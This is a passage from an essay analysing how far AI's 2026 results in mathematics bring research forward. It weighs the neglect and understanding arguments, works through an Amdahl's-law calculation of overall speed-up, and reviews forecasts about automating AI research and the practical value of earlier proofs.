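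VentureBeat also exaggerates how slow people were, saying that for most of history a landmark conjecture was resolved perhaps once a decade. Pagel counted about three human solutions a year among the famous problems on Wikipedia's list in the decade before 2026. VentureBeat may be using a stricter definition of "landmark", and "most of history" covers much more than the last decade, but the slower rate makes any AI result look more dramatic.

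The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a subtler version of the mistake in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), when he describes the October release as hundreds of important results that the world's top mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to get. That is true of some of the results, but nobody knows how long anyone had tried to get most of them.

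### Neglected problems and cheap attention

The best mundane explanation of AI's record in mathematics is that it solved problems people had neglected. Wood applied this to the unit distance counterexample, saying her co-authors could have found it if someone had brought them together. Litt adds in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that AI has so far been most productive when used to go through whole lists of problems and solve some of them, whereas a human mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. He suspects that mathematicians have missed some good results because they specialise and rarely look for tools outside their own field.

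If this is right, AI has mainly contributed attention, which can greatly shorten the wait for a solution. In the earlier example, a problem that needed only 2 person-years of work was 20 years from a solution. If AI adds the equivalent of ten person-years of attention annually, the wait falls to about ten weeks, even if AI is no cleverer than the people it replaces. If thousands of problems are neglected, plentiful attention can speed up research a great deal. So the argument from neglect lowers our estimate of AI's ability more than our estimate of its effect.

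Neglect also doesn't explain the hardest results. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström spent years in the 1990s and early 2000s on questions in percolation theory, which studies how connected paths form in random networks. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) links to five papers from OpenAI's release that address problems he had put "so much effort" into and failed to solve.

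Another example is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to compute even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new code, built by a "crazy recursive construction", so the proof seems to involve more than applying an old theorem that others had overlooked.

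On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that computer scientists have treated this as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers computed from a square table of numbers by formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. A short series of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant, and the conjecture was that no comparably short series exists for the permanent. Because the companies released their proofs on the same day, neither advanced the date by much compared with the other, but together they may have advanced it by decades compared with people who had only the tools of 2024.

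Litt wrote in May that well-known problems are seldom solved by a clever argument and usually need new theory. He also wrote that AI had so far had minimal impact on his own field, though he expected that to change soon. A lack of earlier attention from mathematicians is still a good explanation for why AI could solve many of the smaller problems of 2026, but it is a poor explanation for the well-known ones.

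### If the product is understanding

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, gives a different reason to think AI may have changed less than it seems. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he argues that proving theorems was never the hard part of his best work. For a result he calls Theorem 0.5, the hard part was sensing that "something like Theorem 0.5" should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to state. Once he had the right definitions, he knew that it was true and that the proof would be straightforward. Other mathematicians later wrote a 700-page book based partly on his language. Bessis used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and settling it did far more for his reputation than the definition had.

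He takes his motto from William Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." As a young man, Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Understanding AI recounts how other mathematicians then left the subject, partly because he explained his ideas much less well than he proved his theorems. A rapid series of proofs can therefore end a line of research even when a human finds them.

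On this view, estimates of counterfactual research time overstate how much time AI saved, because they leave out the time people need to understand its proofs. Suppose people would have found a proof they understood in 30 years, and that they need five years to understand the AI's proof. AI has then brought the theorem forward by 30 years but understanding of it by only 25. For the unit distance problem the difference was tiny, because nine mathematicians had a short, readable version by the day of the announcement. Reading the 250,000 or more pages of the Riemann hypothesis proof at 30 pages every working day would take more than 30 years, so AI may have barely brought understanding forward unless someone finds a shorter proof. If people stop looking for one because the problem is "solved", AI could even delay understanding.

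The physicist Gambhir (2026) makes the point satirically in *Why are we even doing all this?* by imagining Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book, as the most successful research institution in history. The library holds a proof of every provable theorem, but nobody can find or understand the proofs.

Litt has used the same library to argue the opposite. If it had excellent guides who could find and explain any proof, he thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and start asking questions at once. So the value of the results depends on how good the guides are. In October, Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI, but when she asked Astra what one central part of the proof achieved, it pieced the answer together from all over the paper.

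Ding's comparison of AI and human texts gives Bessis some support. The AI texts emphasize having settled the problem more than the human papers do, by 1.01 standard deviations. The human papers put more emphasis on explaining methods (1.18), raising further questions (1.09) and stating limits (0.72). But the human papers dealt with problems that AI later solved or advanced, so few of them can have reported a full solution. An author who hasn't solved a problem naturally claims less and leaves more questions open. A fairer comparison would use human papers that solved famous problems.

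Patel quotes Toby Ord, who wrote that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find deep new fields of study. Patel replies more bluntly here, pointing out that AI solved a Millennium Problem without being able to do either. His point shows how much AI can do before it acquires the abilities that Bessis values most, and nobody knows how long it will lack them. But it doesn't answer Bessis, who never said that proving theorems required such questions.

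### The bottleneck calculation

Bessis's argument can be put into numbers. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, 30 of which go into work that AI can make 1,000 times faster. Those 30 weeks shrink to about an hour. The other 70 remain, so the whole project goes only 100 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster,

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

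Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The size of s hardly matters when p is small. If AI made the 30 weeks of work ten times faster, the whole project would go 1.37 times as fast, compared with 1.43 times if AI made that work 1,000 times faster. So we can't infer much about the pace of research from an estimate that AI took an hour to prove a theorem that would have taken humans ten years, unless we also know what share of research consists of proving theorems.

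The table shows what happens as the share rises.

| Share of the work that becomes 1,000 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

If AI's share of research work grew by ten percentage points a year from 30%, research would go twice as fast after two years, five times as fast after five and almost ten times as fast after six. For most of that period, someone who called AI a normal technology would have good evidence. The largest gain would come in the sixth year, when research would approach the pace of a century's progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast doesn't require AI to do everything, because research as a whole can go about ten times as fast even if a tenth of the work never gets any faster.

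Real figures exist for one company, Anthropic. Patel reports the company's own estimate that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR, which spent three months inside the company, concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's figure is higher partly because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, and because it helps most with well-scoped tasks. Both figures fit the upper rows of the table, but Claude's share rose so quickly that it may not stay there for long.

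The calculation leaves out at least two things. Researchers can raise the speed-up by choosing projects with fewer slow steps, such as simulations in place of laboratory work. But faster work can also create new work, which lowers the speed-up. If people had to spend 20 extra weeks checking the AI's output in the 100-week project, the project would take 90 weeks and the speed-up would fall to 1.1. According to Aaronson, by October 7 people had only just begun to read OpenAI's proofs and had understood almost none of them.

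The slow part may also be outside research. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of them argues that more horsepower was only one part of the industrial revolution, and that farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed together. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, Tao similarly compared the present to having cars while the roads are still built for people on horses. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The table supports that objection, since a steady rise in the share produces slow growth followed by fast growth.

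### Does mathematics predict other fields?

Patel changed his mind on this question in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13 he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Problem in 88 hours.

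He thinks AI research will be even easier to automate than mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value one new concept more than a long list of solved conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes their models better, and they can often find out by trying it. Testing thousands of plausible ideas could be what an AI company needs, even though Bessis would hardly call it mathematics.

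Patel's example is itself a claim about how soon people could have solved a problem. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2015 rather than 2017. That may be true, but Douglas already knows the answer, so his claim has the same weakness as an expert's claim that a finished proof would have been easy to find.

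Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side in the discussion, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI can keep improving itself very quickly while the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. On this view, if experiments on large computers are the slow part of AI research, making ideas easier to produce won't speed it up much.

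But Erdil's forecast is hardly mundane, because full automation by 2040 would be faster than almost any earlier change in how people work. He and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan. The range of serious opinion has narrowed so much that a date 14 years away is now the cautious position in such a debate.

Ordinary jobs are the strongest evidence that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof, but a manager's decision or a new theory may take years to judge. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a comment from someone who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel concedes much of this, and has argued for a year and a half that current models are limited in how productive they can be because they can't learn on the job as people do. His forecast depends on automated AI research removing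 that limit, and results in mathematics alone can't show that it will.

### Does the saved time have value?

A theorem proved 50 years early may be worth very little. Shalit (2026), in *What's not new*, writes that even some of the most celebrated results in pure mathematics affect only a handful of other mathematicians. If so, AI could save thousands of person-years of work without much effect on anyone else.

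Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and is among the most widely used calculations. The old method takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and the new one raises the logarithm to a power of about 0.9999999999999. For a trillion measurements, that saves less than one step in a trillion, even if each step takes no longer than before.

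But Aaronson thinks anyone who "harps on this" misunderstands how mathematics progresses. The result broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, and the ideas behind it may matter more than the algorithm. He has no doubt that if people understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they would find uses for some of them. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford likewise points out that many results people pursued for their beauty later proved useful. He argues against keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

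Proving a result sooner doesn't always make it useful sooner. Leonhard Euler proved a theorem about remainders in the eighteenth century that became part of the RSA encryption system in 1977. If he had proved it a hundred years later, RSA could still have appeared in 1977, because the world had no use for RSA before there were computer networks. Similarly, if nobody will need a theorem until 2080, proving it in 2026 instead of 2056 gives its users no extra benefit.

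The date of a discovery matters a great deal when the need for it already exists. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* news page lists a *Washington Post* report that technology companies sped up their encryption upgrades after official warnings about an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. Suppose companies need five years to replace a type of encryption, and people would have taken 15 years to find its weakness without AI. The companies would have finished ten years before that. If AI finds the weakness today and attackers learn of it, the companies' data is exposed for five years. The calendar delay of 15 years clearly matters, but in this case the world would have been better off with it.

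### Do people use the results?

Other mathematicians can use a result quickly. Within weeks of the unit distance disproof, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues had adapted its main idea to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. They could do this because the proof was readable and they knew how to use it. A paper that nobody has understood can help in this way only if another AI system builds on it.

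*Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) borrows Tao's description of this as a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Journals, prizes and doctoral programmes developed when proofs were scarce, so they reward people for finding them. If proofs are abundant, explaining them and choosing good questions become the slow part of the work, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Mathematicians could shift their effort towards those tasks within a few years if universities rewarded it.

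Outside mathematics, Narayanan expects the slow part to be getting everything a company needs besides a capable model. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he describes his team's research on the factors beyond capability that determine whether people can deploy AI agents.

National productivity figures would be slow to show whether AI is speeding up research. If productivity normally grows by 1.5% a year and half of that growth comes from research, doubling the pace of a tenth of all research would raise growth to less than 1.6%, assuming people used the results as quickly as they do now. That change would be too small to pick out from the usual ups and downs. If all research went ten times as fast, growth would rise to more than 8% a year. Delays in using the results could hide even that for a while, but if growth still hadn't risen after ten or fifteen years, Narayanan and Kapoor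 would have been right about the speed.
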